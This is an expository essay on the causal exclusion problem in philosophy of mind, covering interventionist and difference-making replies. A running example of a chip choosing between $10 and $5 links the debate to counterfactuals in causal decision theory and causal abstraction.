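Bennett argues that dualists can't use this defence. Dualists think that only contingent laws connect brains to minds, so on their view the nearest world with the fibres and without the pain is one where such a law fails once and nothing physical changes. The hand still jerks back in that world, so O2 is true. Physicalists who use the defence give up the idea that the mind has causal powers independent of the body's, but she thinks they should never have expected to keep it.

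In *The Exclusion Problem*, Kroedel denies O1 instead. He imagines that the easiest way to have a headache without its actual realizer would be for surgeons to implant some other kind of fibre. The new fibres might lack the right connections, so the hand might no longer reach for an aspirin. This argument works less well for the chip, because p2 is already one of its normal states. If the effect is that the chip gets $10, p2 would produce it too, so O1 is true. Bennett's defence works here because she needs only O2 to fail.

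Her argument itself assumes that M is a sufficient cause. *Overdetermination, Causal Exclusion, and the Insufficiency of Mental Causation* (2024) argues that a plausible physicalism can't establish this, and that mental causes are better understood as necessary for their effects.

Jessica Wilson avoids overdetermination differently, by saying that mental states share causal powers with their physical bases. On the chip, the power to get $10 would belong both to the choice and to p1, while p1 might have further powers, such as warming a neighbouring circuit. A single exercise of the shared power then doesn't count as two causes. Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, argues that the advantages of this strategy come with greater drawbacks than they appear to.

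### Whether the voltages lose out too

The voltages in the chip depend on vast numbers of electrons. If p1 excludes the program's choice as a cause, the electrons seem to exclude p1 by the same reasoning. In the end, only the events of fundamental physics would have effects.

Block adds that physics may have no fundamental level. If every level depends on a lower one, the exclusion principle implies that causal powers drain away without end and nothing causes anything. He imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that nobody knows whether cancer ever causes death, because physicists haven't settled whether there is a bottom level. Any court should reject this argument. Block concludes that the exclusion principle must be wrong, since the lawyer's argument depends on it.

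Kim replies that supervenience usually relates properties of the *same* object. Socrates is good because he is honest, generous, brave and wise, which are all properties of Socrates. An electron in the chip is a different object from the chip, so its properties don't compete with the chip's. Large objects can also do things that their parts can't. A commentary on a paper by Patrick McGivern uses the example of an object's mass, which gives it causal powers that none of its microscopic constituents has. Kim calls the property of having certain parts in a certain arrangement a *micro-based* property, and holds that it has causal powers of its own.

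*Kim's toppling house of cards* discusses Paul Noordhof's rejoinder that the parts and their arrangement pre-empt the micro-based property, just as P was supposed to pre-empt M. If Noordhof is right, the circuit description of the chip is as vulnerable to exclusion as the program description. If Kim is right, p1 keeps its powers, but the choice still competes with p1 because both belong to the chip.

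### Production and dependence

Kim sometimes asks what causal work is left for M once P has done it all. Block answers that laws at different levels can each specify a sufficient cause, and that we can't add up the "work" done at each level as if it came from a fixed supply.

The metaphor is more natural if causation is *production*, in which a cause generates its effect, perhaps by passing on energy as one billiard ball does to another. Kim says this is what he means by causation. The main rival view is that causation is *dependence*: roughly, c causes e if e would not have happened without c. Kim thinks dependence misses something. If several marksmen shoot a prisoner, he would still have died if one of them had held his fire, yet each shot seems to be a cause. Barry Loewer has argued against Kim that contemporary physics has no place for production.

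If dependence is enough for causation, it seems easier for both M and P to be causes. James Woodward, and Christian List with Peter Menzies, have developed replies along these lines. Bennett doubts that changing the theory of causation is enough. Someone who holds the dependence view must still accept that firing squads overdetermine deaths, so she has to distinguish two marksmen from a pain and its neural base, and she can do that only by looking at how the causes are related. Bennett suspects that adopting the dependence view helps mainly by making people more willing to accept her test.

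### Why determinism does not establish closure

On the chip, p1 and the laws fix q. This does not by itself show that q has a sufficient physical cause, as closure requires, because determinism is a claim about states and laws, not causes.

In *Causal Stance*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) mainly object to Kim that causal closure is neither part of physics nor required by it. The equation f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration but doesn't identify any of them as the cause. Someone who wants to control an object normally changes the force to change the acceleration, so a causal model contains the one-way instruction a := f/m, which sets a to f/m. Likewise, heating a room changes the reading on a thermometer, but changing the reading doesn't heat the room. Physics doesn't need this asymmetry, so they conclude that it doesn't need closure, which is a claim about causes.

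They also say that Kim equates closure with determinism. This seems unfair to his 2005 book, where a footnote distinguishes closure from determinism, by which he means there that every physical event has a physical cause, and adds that closure should make sense even if some physical events have no causes. But their logical point stands, because a state can be sufficient for another under the laws without being a sufficient cause of it. For example, where the laws fix the past as well as the future, tomorrow's state of the world fixes p1 today, but nobody thinks that it caused p1.

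Kroedel notes another gap. Determinism concerns all the laws, including any that connect minds to later physical events. If there are such laws, the physical past and the physical laws alone might not determine those events. He closes the gap by assuming that laws connecting minds and bodies relate only simultaneous states.

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi then describe a system where closure is supposed to fail. A higher level selects equations, and a feedback mechanism adjusts the lower level until it satisfies them. In their causal model the higher level changes the lower one, although physics describes the whole as a single deterministic system. But physical parts of the higher level make the selection, and Kim would surely count these as physical causes, so the system is not a counterexample to closure in his sense.

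Marras and Yli-Vakkuri question where Kim places the burden of proof. Psychologists and biologists talk about causes all the time, while fundamental physics doesn't use the concept. They therefore think we should accept that mental events have effects, and that philosophers need an argument to show that events have effects in virtue of their physical properties.

### What would be false if decisions had no effects

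If the argument succeeds and decisions are not physical events, then every explanation that cites a decision as a cause is false. People would be passive observers of what their bodies do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, and it would make little sense to hold them responsible. Kim adds that people would also lose knowledge, because perception, memory and reasoning are causal processes. Jerry Fodor wrote that if his wanting isn't causally responsible for his reaching, then practically everything he believes is false and "it's the end of the world" (quoted in Kroedel's *Mental Causation*).

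If the exclusion argument applied to the chip, it would be false that the log reads "$10" because the program picked $10. But even on Kim's picture, the link between the choice and the entry is lawful and supports counterfactuals, so it could still be true that the log would have read "$5" if the program had picked $5. The designer could therefore keep this action counterfactual even without the causal explanation.

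Kim's premises don't give the designer a way to evaluate this counterfactual. They concern whether the actual choice can cause anything that its realizer, p1, doesn't already cause. Bennett's test separates that choice from p1 but doesn't replace it with a different choice. Kim comes closest to the designer's problem when he argues that P is a cause because, without P, M would have been absent too. In 1998 he assumed that no other physical base for M would have been available, but on the chip, p2 might have been. Before the designer can say what would have followed, she has to know whether the chip would have been in p2, p3 or p4 if it had not been in p1.

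## Interventions and difference-making as replies to exclusion

Kim asked what was left for a mental state to produce once its physical base had produced the behaviour. James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) starts instead from the way medical researchers test whether a drug cures a disease. They change who takes it and see whether recovery changes too. On the resulting theory, called *interventionism*, X causes Y, roughly, if someone could change Y by changing X in the right way. A wish to greet a friend then looks like a clear cause of waving, since a good way to stop someone waving is to change that wish. Most of the dispute is about what "in the right way" means.

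### Causal models and interventions

A *causal model* consists of variables and equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable as a function of others. *Mental Causation by Causal Modelling*, a chapter of Kroedel's book, has an example in which lightning strikes a house and a sprinkler puts out the fire. In a slightly simplified version, L is 1 if lightning strikes, S is 1 if the sprinkler comes on, and B is 1 if the house burns down. Each variable is 0 otherwise.

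```
L := 1
S := L
B := L × (1 − S)
```

Here := again means "is set to". As things are, S is 1 and B is 0. To find what would have happened without the sprinkler, we replace its equation with S := 0 and leave the other two alone. B is then 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, so the house would have burned down. Someone who merely heard that the sprinkler had stayed off would instead conclude that there had been no lightning and so no fire.

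A model of the chip needs only two lines, with C for the choice and G for the money it gets:

```
C := 10
G := C
```

If we replace the first line with C := 5, G becomes 5.

An *intervention* is a change that comes from outside the model and replaces an equation in this way. Woodward gives four conditions for a variable I to count as an intervention variable for X with respect to Y. In a drug trial, X might be whether a patient takes the drug, Y whether she recovers, and I a coin toss.

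1. I causes X. The toss settles who gets the drug.
2. I acts as a switch for the other causes of X. Once the coin has landed, patients can't get the drug in some other way.
3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X. Winning the toss must not help patients recover by cheering them up, for example.
4. I is statistically independent of every cause of Y that acts by a path outside X. The winners must not tend to be younger or healthier.

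If recovery changes with the toss and all four conditions hold, the drug must be responsible.

Woodward then defines causes relative to a set of variables. X is a *direct cause* of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while every other variable in the set stays fixed at some value. A *contributing cause* acts through a chain of direct causes, and an intervention on it must change Y while the variables off that chain stay fixed. X causes Y without qualification if it causes Y relative to at least one set of variables. The intervention must be possible, but humans don't have to be able to perform it.

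Holding other variables fixed helps with Kim's complaint about marksmen, who all seem to cause a death that would have happened without any one of them. In another example from *Mental Causation by Causal Modelling*, an apprentice assassin shoots the victim while an expert stands by, ready to fire if the apprentice loses his nerve. The victim would have died without the apprentice's shot. But the expert did not fire, and if we hold that fixed, the death depends on the apprentice's shot. Similarly, if we set all but one of Kim's marksmen to "does not fire", whether the prisoner lives depends on whether the remaining one fires.

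These definitions don't restrict X to physical variables. If changing someone's decision would change what her arm does, her decision is a cause of the movement. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober proposed an experiment that would make the old metaphysical dispute about mental causation an empirical one. The experimenter would hold fixed any common causes of the mental state and the movement, change the mental state, and see whether the movement changes.

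### How the physical base gets in the way

Baumgartner argues in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* that Woodward's own conditions make such an experiment impossible. Let M be a decision to wave, P its physical base, and B the wave.

1. M supervenes on P, so anything that changes M also changes P.
2. P causes B.
3. Supervenience is not causation, so the path from P to B does not go through M.
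4. Suppose that I is an intervention variable for M with respect to B. It changes M, so by step 1 it changes P as well.
5. I is then correlated with a cause of B that acts by a path outside M, which condition 4 forbids. If I affects B by way of P, it violates condition 3 too.
6. So no intervention on M with respect to B is possible, and by Woodward's definition M does not cause B.

This result is awkward for nonreductive physicalists who adopted interventionism to avoid Kim's exclusion argument. Here the definition of causation itself excludes M, without the separate principle that Kim needed.

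An engineer who wants the program to pick $5 has to put the chip's circuit in p3 or p4. The new voltages then change the log through the wiring. She can't change the choice without changing the voltages.

Leaving P out of the model doesn't help, because Woodward's conditions apply to all the causes of B, not only those in the model. To see why, suppose that doctors give a useless drug mainly to healthier patients, who would have recovered anyway. If a researcher could ignore health by leaving it out of her model, the doctors' decisions would count as interventions, and the drug would seem to work.

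Applied consistently, though, the argument seems to eliminate too many causes. Total cholesterol is the sum of low-density cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and high-density cholesterol, which helps prevent it, so nobody can change the total while holding both parts fixed. Researchers also can't vary whether patients take a drug while holding its chemistry fixed, but they don't conclude that drugs have no effects. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, adds that for any variable we can define another that is logically connected to it, so nothing would cause anything if we always had to hold such variables fixed.

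### Woodward's exemption and Baumgartner's rejoinder

According to Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, exclusion arguments rest on mistakes about what to hold fixed. His revised definition keeps the first two conditions on an intervention variable and adds an exception to the others. In Baumgartner's reconstruction they become:

- 3*. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X, or through a variable that has a relation of supervenience or definition to X.
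- 4*. I is statistically independent of every cause of Y, except for causes on a path through X or through such a variable.

The definition of a cause makes a similar exception. When we test whether X causes Y, we no longer hold fixed the physical bases of X and Y. An intervention on a decision is therefore allowed to change the brain, which it cannot avoid doing. When the engineer moves the chip from p1 to p3, she intervenes on its choice and the log entry changes, so the choice counts as a cause of the entry. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, again argues that a realizer is not a confounder. An intervention on the higher-level variable changes the realizer at the same time, to one that fits the variable's new value.

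More than one realizer may fit, and the effect can depend on which one occurs. A rise in total cholesterol increases the risk of heart disease if it comes from low-density cholesterol and reduces the risk if it comes from high-density cholesterol, so "What would happen if total cholesterol rose?" has no single answer. Woodward's condition of *realization independence* requires an intervention to have the same effect whichever realizer it brings about. The chip satisfies this condition for money, because it gets $5 in both p3 and p4, but it may not satisfy it for heat. So the designer can say what the chip would get if it picked $5 without choosing between p3 and p4, but she may have to choose before she can say whether a neighbouring circuit would overheat.

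Baumgartner's rejoinder is that the revised definition can't distinguish a mental state that does something from one that merely accompanies its physical base. He compares two causal structures:

```
   M is a cause             M is idle

   M ------> B              M        B
                                     ^
   P ------> B              P -------|
```

In both structures, M supervenes on P. The only experiment that could distinguish them would change M while holding P fixed. B should then change if M is a cause, but not if M is idle. Supervenience makes this experiment impossible, so every experiment that anyone could perform gives the same results for both structures. Yet the revised definition counts M as a cause whenever a change in M and P goes with a change in B. Since the evidence doesn't favor either structure, a philosopher who believes that mental states are idle has good reason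 to reject the definition.

Baumgartner also doubts the comparison with cholesterol and drugs. Total cholesterol is nothing over and above its parts, and medical researchers assume that a drug works through its chemistry, so there is no second process to confound the data. Some nonreductive physicalists hold that mental states have causal powers that their realizers lack, so they can't rely on a comparison that assumes reduction.

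Woodward answers that causal structures differ only if they differ in what someone could manipulate. On this view, the two diagrams depict the same causal structure, and it is a mistake to ask which is correct. Baumgartner replies that the choice of diagram then becomes a convention, and that a convention of drawing as few arrows as possible would favour the diagram in which the mind has no effects.

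This exchange weakens the case that an experiment could refute *epiphenomenalism*, the view that mental states have no effects. It matters less to the designer, because both diagrams imply the same log entries if the engineer were to make the chip pick $5.

### Which variables belong in the same model

Weslake offers a different repair, which makes no special exception for supervenience. He starts from a general rule that variables belong in the same model only if independent interventions could, in principle, set every proper subset of them to any combination of their values. This rule excludes any model that contains both a decision and a physical base that guarantees it. He then rewrites conditions 3 and 4 so that they apply only within models that contain I, X and Y. Since P never occurs in a model with M, it can't be a rival path or a confounder. The patients' health still can, because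 health and the drug can belong to the same model.

Sober had reached a similar conclusion from probabilities. In the account he considers, a positive causal factor must raise the probability of its effect in at least one background context and lower it in none. If the context includes P, we can't check whether M raises the probability of B, because there are no cases with P and without M to compare. The probability of B given P without M is 0/0, like the conditional probability for an agent certain not to take the $5. Sober concludes that P can't be part of the background.

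Weslake's repair also has different consequences for physicalists and dualists. Dualists think that a decision could in principle vary while the brain stayed the same, so they must allow a model that includes both as variables. If the brain is sufficient for the movement, the decision then makes no further difference. Physicalists avoid this result because they think such variation is impossible. Bennett also wanted a solution that works for physicalists but not for dualists.

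But the repair works only if the physical cause of the behaviour guarantees the mental state. Many philosophers think it often doesn't, because they think what a belief is about depends partly on the believer's surroundings. Suppose the believer's brain state P1 and her surroundings P2 together guarantee a belief M. If we change M by changing her surroundings but not her brain, her behaviour stays the same. If we hold her surroundings fixed, we can change M only by changing her brain, and her behaviour may change. Causation requires only one suitable model, so M still counts as a cause.

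Weslake admits that this counts too many things as causes. The meaning of the digits on a pocket calculator depends on its circuits and on how people interpret them. If we hold the interpretation fixed, changing the meaning requires changing the circuits, and that may change the output. But meanings don't cause a calculator's output. The case of a match lighting in air has the same structure. Air consists of oxygen and other gases, and only the oxygen matters to the flame, yet the presence of air does cause the match to light. Interventionists still have to explain why minds are like the air and not like the meanings of the digits. He thinks that until they do, they lack a fully principled reason to reject exclusion.

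The chip could have a similar problem. If "picks $10" meant "moves its arm towards the $10 bill", someone could make the chip pick $5 by swapping the bills and leaving the chip in p1. The log entry would still be "$10", but it would be "$5" if she had changed the voltages instead. To avoid this ambiguity, the designer has to define the choice by the state of the circuit alone, as the example does.

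Vera Hoffmann-Kolss has questioned whether a rule about independent settings is enough on its own. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, credit her with several cases in which variables pass the test despite depending on each other non-causally. A simple example, not hers, involves two jars of coins. Whether the total is even depends non-causally on whether the number in the first jar is even, yet we can set the two in any combination by adjusting the second jar. To exclude such cases, Gebharter and Sekatskaya also require that the variables in a model describe distinct events that don't overlap in space and time.

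Even with both restrictions, they derive a contradiction from the assumption that M causes some effect E. If M causes E, some suitable set of variables contains M and E but not P. Replacing M with P gives another suitable set, because a realizer takes up no more space or time than what it realizes. Since changing M changes E, and every change in M comes with a change in P, P also causes E. The same substitution shows that any intervention variable I for M also causes P. I therefore affects E by one path through M and another through P, and whenever it changes M it also changes P. By definition, I is then not an intervention variable for M. The argument requires neither closure nor a ban on overdetermination, so it threatens both physicalists and dualists who accept supervenience.

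Weslake's definition would avoid the contradiction, because it ignores any path that can't appear in a model with M. Gebharter and Sekatskaya keep a definition that counts all paths and weaken supervenience instead. They suggest that a physical state might fix only the probabilities of mental states. In their example there are two mental states, m1 and m2, and four physical states, here written b1 to b4:

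| Physical state | Probability of m1 | Probability of m2 |
|---|---|---|
| b1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| b2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| b4 | 0 | 1 |

A brain in b2 is equally likely to have m1 or m2, so an intervention that satisfies even the strict conditions could switch it from one to the other and leave it in b2. Proponents of this weaker supervenience compare it to a change in views of causation. Philosophers once assumed that causes necessitate their effects, but many now accept causes that only make their effects more or less probable. Carl Craver considered the same weakening earlier and found it conceptually possible but neither well motivated nor helpful.

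If a decision could change a movement while the brain stayed the same, the brain would not have been sufficient for the movement, contrary to closure. Gebharter and Sekatskaya acknowledge this and say that one can either give up closure or keep it and let mental states affect only other mental states. Under the second option, thoughts can cause other thoughts, but a decision plays no part in raising an arm. Neither option helps with the chip, because its voltages fix its choice.

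### When a choice excludes its own voltages

Christian List and Peter Menzies gave the dispute a surprising turn. List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-reductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2009, argue that a mental cause can exclude its physical realizer. They treat causes as *difference-makers*. F makes a difference to G if two counterfactuals are true:

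- (D1) If F were present, G would be present.
- (D2) If F were absent, G would be absent.

A counterfactual is true if its "then" clause holds in all the *nearest* possible worlds where its "if" clause is true. The nearest worlds are those most like the actual world.

Suppose that the chip picks $10 and gets it. The choice satisfies D1, since the chip gets $10 in both p1 and p2. It also satisfies D2, since if the chip had not picked $10, it would have been in p3 or p4 and got $5. So the choice made the difference to the payout. p1 also satisfies D1, since the chip gets $10 in p1. But suppose that if the chip had not been in p1, it would have been in p2. It would then still have picked $10 and got it, so p1 fails D2 and did not make the difference to the payout.

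List and Menzies call a causal relation *realization-insensitive* when the effect would still occur after a small change of realizer. The higher-level cause then excludes the realizer. They don't claim this always happens. If the nearest alternative to p1 were p3, both the choice and p1 would be difference-makers. And if the effect happens only in p1, such as the warming of a neighbouring circuit, p1 can exclude the choice.

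| Effect | Nearest alternative to p1 | Does the choice make the difference? | Does p1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip gets $10 | p2 | Yes | No |
| Chip gets $10 | p3 | Yes | Yes |
| Neighbouring circuit warms up (only in p1) | p2 | No | Yes |

List and Menzies conclude that the exclusion principle is true of some systems and false of others, and that we have to examine a system to find out whether it holds there. This improves on Kim's version, which was supposed to hold for every system as a matter of metaphysics.

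The approach also undermines a step in Kim's argument, that one mental state can cause another only by causing the second state's physical base. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* discusses a related proposal by Lei Zhong, and illustrates it with a machine that shows a red patch when someone presses a button. Pressing the button causes the patch to be red but doesn't cause it to be scarlet, because the same press could have produced crimson. Similarly, a choice might cause a log entry without causing the particular voltages that store it, if other voltages could have stored it.

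Zhong objected that mental causes that exclude physical ones would violate the completeness of physics. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* replies, crediting Weslake, that a state can be sufficient for an effect without making the difference to it. For example, p1 is sufficient for getting $10 but doesn't make the difference to it. Completeness therefore survives if it requires only sufficient physical causes. But Kim can then restate his worry in terms of sufficient causes, and the result about difference-makers doesn't answer that worry unless causation is difference-making.

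### Which worlds are nearest

The chip's choice excludes p1 only if p2 is among the nearest alternatives to p1, which depends on how we measure nearness. Suppose p3 differs from p1 in the voltage of one transistor, while p2 differs from p1 in the voltages of hundreds. If we count transistors, p3 is nearer, and p1 is a difference-maker. If we care most about keeping the program in the same state, p2 is nearer. But then we have used the program's choice to decide which worlds matter, so we should expect to find that the choice is the cause.

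Sometimes how a system is built gives us a reason to prefer one measure. Digital circuits are built to treat a range of voltages as the same bit, so a slight fluctuation rarely changes what a program does. If p1 and p2 differ by such a fluctuation, it is natural to say that if the chip had not been in p1, it would have been in p2. Brains may be similarly robust, but that is an empirical question.

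To let physical causes exclude higher-level ones, List and Menzies also assume that other worlds can be as near to the actual world as it is to itself. D1 can then be false even when F and G both occur. On the philosopher David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, no other world is that near, so D1 is true whenever F and G both occur. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* uses the example of Alice, a pigeon trained to peck at scarlet things and nothing else, who sees a scarlet patch and pecks. On Lewis's account, the patch's being red counts as a cause, because it was red, she pecked, and she would not have pecked if it had not been red. On List and Menzies's account, redness is not a cause if a crimson patch was a close enough possibility, because she would have ignored it though it is also red.

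The first row of the table doesn't need this assumption. There, p1 fails because D2 is false, and Lewis's rule about the actual world doesn't affect D2, which concerns worlds without p1. The third row does need the assumption, because otherwise the choice would pass D1 automatically and would also pass D2, since the neighbouring circuit warms up only in p1.

Woodward accepts neither kind of exclusion. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *Causal and Explanatory Autonomy*, trace his disagreement with List and Menzies to their different standards for causation. Woodward counts X as a cause of Y if *some* intervention on X would change Y, while List and Menzies require the effect to be absent in *all* the nearest worlds without the cause. An engineer can move the chip from p1 to p3, and it then gets $5, so by Woodward's standard p1 is a cause of the payout, as is the choice. Moving the chip to p2 wouldn't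 change the payout, but Woodward doesn't require every change of state to do so.

Marras and Yli-Vakkuri generalize this into an argument for closure. If a higher-level event H causes E, some intervention that removes H would also remove E. That intervention must remove every possible realizer of H, including the actual one. So some intervention on the actual realizer removes E, and the realizer also causes E. On this view, List and Menzies were wrong to hold that mental causes can exclude physical ones, and Kim's mistake was to accept the exclusion principle.

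*Proportionality* is the requirement that a cause be neither too specific nor too general for its effect. Stephen Yablo introduced it into this debate in 1992. Woodward (2014), in *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, defends a different interventionism from List and Menzies's, and he rejects proportionality as a condition on causation. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri think proportionality is more plausible as a condition on explanation. "The chip was in p1" would be a poor explanation of why it got $10, because it wrongly suggests that p2 would have led to a different result.

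Much of the conflict disappears if we use a better variable. In an example from The Brains Blog's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, a picture weighs 32 pounds and falls, as it would have at any weight over 20. "It weighed 32 pounds" seems too specific, but a variable for weight, with an equation that gives the result at every weight, leaves nothing out. We can do the same with the chip. Let S be its physical state, with four possible values:

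```
G := 10 if S is p1 or p2
G := 5  if S is p3 or p4
```

These two lines are the two cases of one equation. They contain everything the program-level model contains about the payout, and also show which voltage changes would matter. Nobody has to decide whether the choice or p1 is the real cause, or whether p2 is nearer than p3. For the designer, this is probably the most useful result of the whole dispute, but it depends on someone already knowing the equation.

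### Counterfactuals as seen from the workbench

Interventionists and difference-making theorists explain causation with counterfactuals, so they need some counterfactuals to start from. To show that the chip's choice makes a difference, List and Menzies need the premise that if the chip had not picked $10, it would not have got $10. Since the chip has only two options, this is the kind of action counterfactual the designer wanted to define. The premise is fair in an argument against Kim, because hardly anyone doubts it, but using it to define action counterfactuals would be circular.

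Woodward's theory also doesn't explain what makes the counterfactuals true. Weslake assumes that every counterfactual in a causal model is true, and says that the model represents these truths without creating them. He also points out that interventionism doesn't reduce causation to anything else, because the definition of an intervention already uses the word "causes". Authors who want to explain the truth of the counterfactuals have to add something to the theory. *Mental Causation by Causal Modelling* assumes determinism and adopts Lewis's account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* discusses Alexander Reutlinger's suggestion that we could replace interventions with imagined small miracles, in Lewis's sense, that set a variable to a new value.

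An engineer with the chip on her workbench has none of these problems. She can put the circuit in p3, see what it yields, and put it back. She is not part of the chip, and her prediction that the circuit will be in p1 tomorrow doesn't affect what she sees today.

Suppose she now writes the equation G := C into the chip's program. The chip can calculate that it would get $5 if it picked $5, even when it knows it will pick $10, so the model passes the first two of the five tests. It also avoids the spurious proof that misled agent A, because the equation gives 10 for a choice of $10 whatever the chip will do.

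But the engineer has already done the difficult part by deciding that C was a variable and which transistors it stood for, and by knowing that G := C would still hold after she replaced the equation for C. The third test requires an agent to work this out from inside the world, perhaps from a description that mentions only transistors and its own source code. Once she has a causal model, the engineer can use Woodward's conditions to check whether a particular change counts as an intervention on the choice, but the conditions don't specify how the chip should find the model, or which of the many true statements about itself it should set aside when it imagines picking $5.

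## Treating one's own action as an outside intervention

The chip could use the engineer's method. To score the $5, it would calculate what would happen if somebody reached in and set its choice to $5, regardless of what its circuits were about to do. It would do the same for the $10 and take the banknote with the higher score. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who did much to develop causal models, writes this intervention as do(A = a), where A is the action variable and a is its new value. A rule that scores every action this way is one version of causal decision theory.

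### Cutting the arrows into the choice

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) applies the rule to agents that are part of their environments. Such an agent can view an action as something it chooses or as something its environment causes. In the paper's example, looking at cat pictures online is a way to put off work, but it may also be a sign of bad air in the room.

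Their simplest model has three variables. The hidden state, s, covers facts that the agent can't see, including facts about itself. The action is a, and e is what the agent observes afterwards. The hidden state influences both of the others, and the action influences the observation:

```
       s
     /   \
    v     v
    a --> e
```

P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a)

The middle factor describes how the hidden state influences the action. To intervene on the action, we delete that factor, which amounts to cutting the arrow from s to a, and put the chosen action into the last factor. Summing over the hidden states gives

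P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s)

An agent that follows evidential decision theory would use this instead:

P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s | a)

The two formulas differ only in the final factor.

Suppose the chip is certain that its hidden state will lead it to pick $10. For the $5, P(s | a) is then the familiar 0/0. But P(s) is 1 for the actual hidden state, and the equation G := C gives the payout whatever led to the choice:

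- do(A = 5): probability 1 of getting $5, so the score is $5.
- do(A = 10): probability 1 of getting $10, so the score is $10.

The chip takes the $10, and the rule passes the first two of the five tests, as the engineer's equation did.

The rule also helps the agent that scored the $10 at −$40 because it would take the money only after radiation damage. Suppose the chance of damage is one in a million. If the agent intervenes instead of conditioning, that chance is the same whichever amount it takes. After subtracting the expected cost of the $50 repair, the agent scores the $10 at $10 − 0.000001 × $50, or $9.99995, and the $5 at $4.99995.

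For this to work, the agent needs a value for P(e | s, a) even when it never takes action a in state s. The chip gets this value from its equation. If it had to estimate the value from its own past choices, it would be dividing by zero again. Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to give every action a nonzero probability in every hidden state, because otherwise the agent could not condition on the action. They also assume that the agent follows a deterministic policy, and they admit that this makes the model wrong about the agent.

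The fourth test was that a wrong verdict should not make itself true. Suppose the designer made a mistake, and the chip's equation gives a payout of $0 for taking the $10. The chip then takes the $5 every time and never discovers the error. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a bad counterfactual can cut off the feedback that would have corrected it, and that happens here. But the equation is still false, and anyone who tests the payout can show that it is. By contrast, agent A's refusal of the $10 made true the sentence it had proved. So the rule passes the fourth test, although the designer still has to find a way for the chip to discover her mistakes.

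Cutting the arrow into an action discards the evidence that the action provides about its causes, and people disagree about whether an agent should use that evidence. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes people fond of cats and also makes them ill. Someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it would be pleasant but would also be evidence of having the parasite, so an agent that follows evidential decision theory declines. An agent that uses do(a) pets the kitten, because this can't give it the parasite, and most people would probably agree with that choice. An agent using the same rule takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where there is much less agreement. In a 2009 survey of philosophers with 931 responses, 31.4 percent favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 percent favoured taking one.

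### One setting, several physical states

The expression do(A = 5) doesn't say whether to put the circuit in p3 or in p4, just as a target for total cholesterol doesn't say which kind to change. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give two versions of the cholesterol case with made-up numbers, where LDL is the harmful kind and HDL the protective kind:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Chance of heart disease, version 1 | Chance of heart disease, version 2 |
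|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In version 1, a doctor who sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium may leave her with a 10 percent chance of heart disease or an 80 percent chance, depending on how he does it. In the population, 20 percent of people have high HDL and 40 percent, independently, have high LDL, so the overall rate of heart disease is about 48 percent. The same treatment target can therefore leave the patient much better or much worse off than average. The doctor can't predict the result by observing people whose total is already medium, because about 61 percent of them have heart disease, a rate that neither treatment produces.

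In version 2, the chance is 30 percent however the doctor reaches the target, so Spirtes and Scheines call this effect determinate. But the same intervention can be determinate for one effect and not for another. In their example, HDL also causes a second disease, whose chance is 90 percent if the doctor raises HDL and 20 percent if he doesn't.

The chip can face the same ambiguity. Suppose p1 and p4 overheat a neighbouring circuit, which costs $8, and p3 does not. The chip is on course for p1, so it will pick $10 and end up with $2. If it picked $5 through p3, it would end up with $5, but through p4 it would lose $3. Whether it should switch to the $5 depends on which of these do(A = 5) means.

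Spirtes and Scheines consider several ways to answer a question like this: reporting the whole range of results, putting probabilities on the underlying states, or replying "can't tell". For the chip, putting probabilities on the states makes the $5 the better choice if the probability of p3 is above 5/8, but somebody has to supply that probability. Spirtes and Scheines consider it misleading to report a single result as if it were the only one. A randomized trial would produce a single result like this, and nothing in the trial would show that it depended on how the researchers had changed the total.

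### When two levels of description agree

*Causal abstraction* is the theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful summary of a more detailed one. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, introduced a condition that they call an *exact transformation*. It uses two translations. The first, τ, turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one. The second, ω, turns each permitted intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the simple one. For every permitted intervention i, the following must hold when nothing is random:

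τ(result of i in the detailed model) = result of ω(i) in the simple model

There are two ways to get from a change in the circuit to a result for the program, and they must agree. For the change that puts the chip in p3, we can run the circuit, find that it pays $5, and translate the result as "picks $5, gets $5". We can also translate the change first, as do(A = 5), and then run the program, which gives the same result. Putting the chip in p4 also gives this result both ways, so do(A = 5) is unambiguous.

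Both models can also include the temperature of the neighbouring circuit. When the circuit runs, its neighbour is cool under p3 and hot under p4. But both changes translate into do(A = 5), for which the program-level model gives only one temperature. It must be wrong about one of the changes, so the transformation is not exact. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that ambiguous interventions generally arise when someone uses a simple model that is not an exact transformation of the detailed one. They mention studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether raising total cholesterol was harmful.

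There may be no right simple model for the designer to find. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that total cholesterol and heart disease may have no adequate causal model, because a model in which cholesterol causes the disease and one in which the disease causes cholesterol both give wrong predictions for some interventions.

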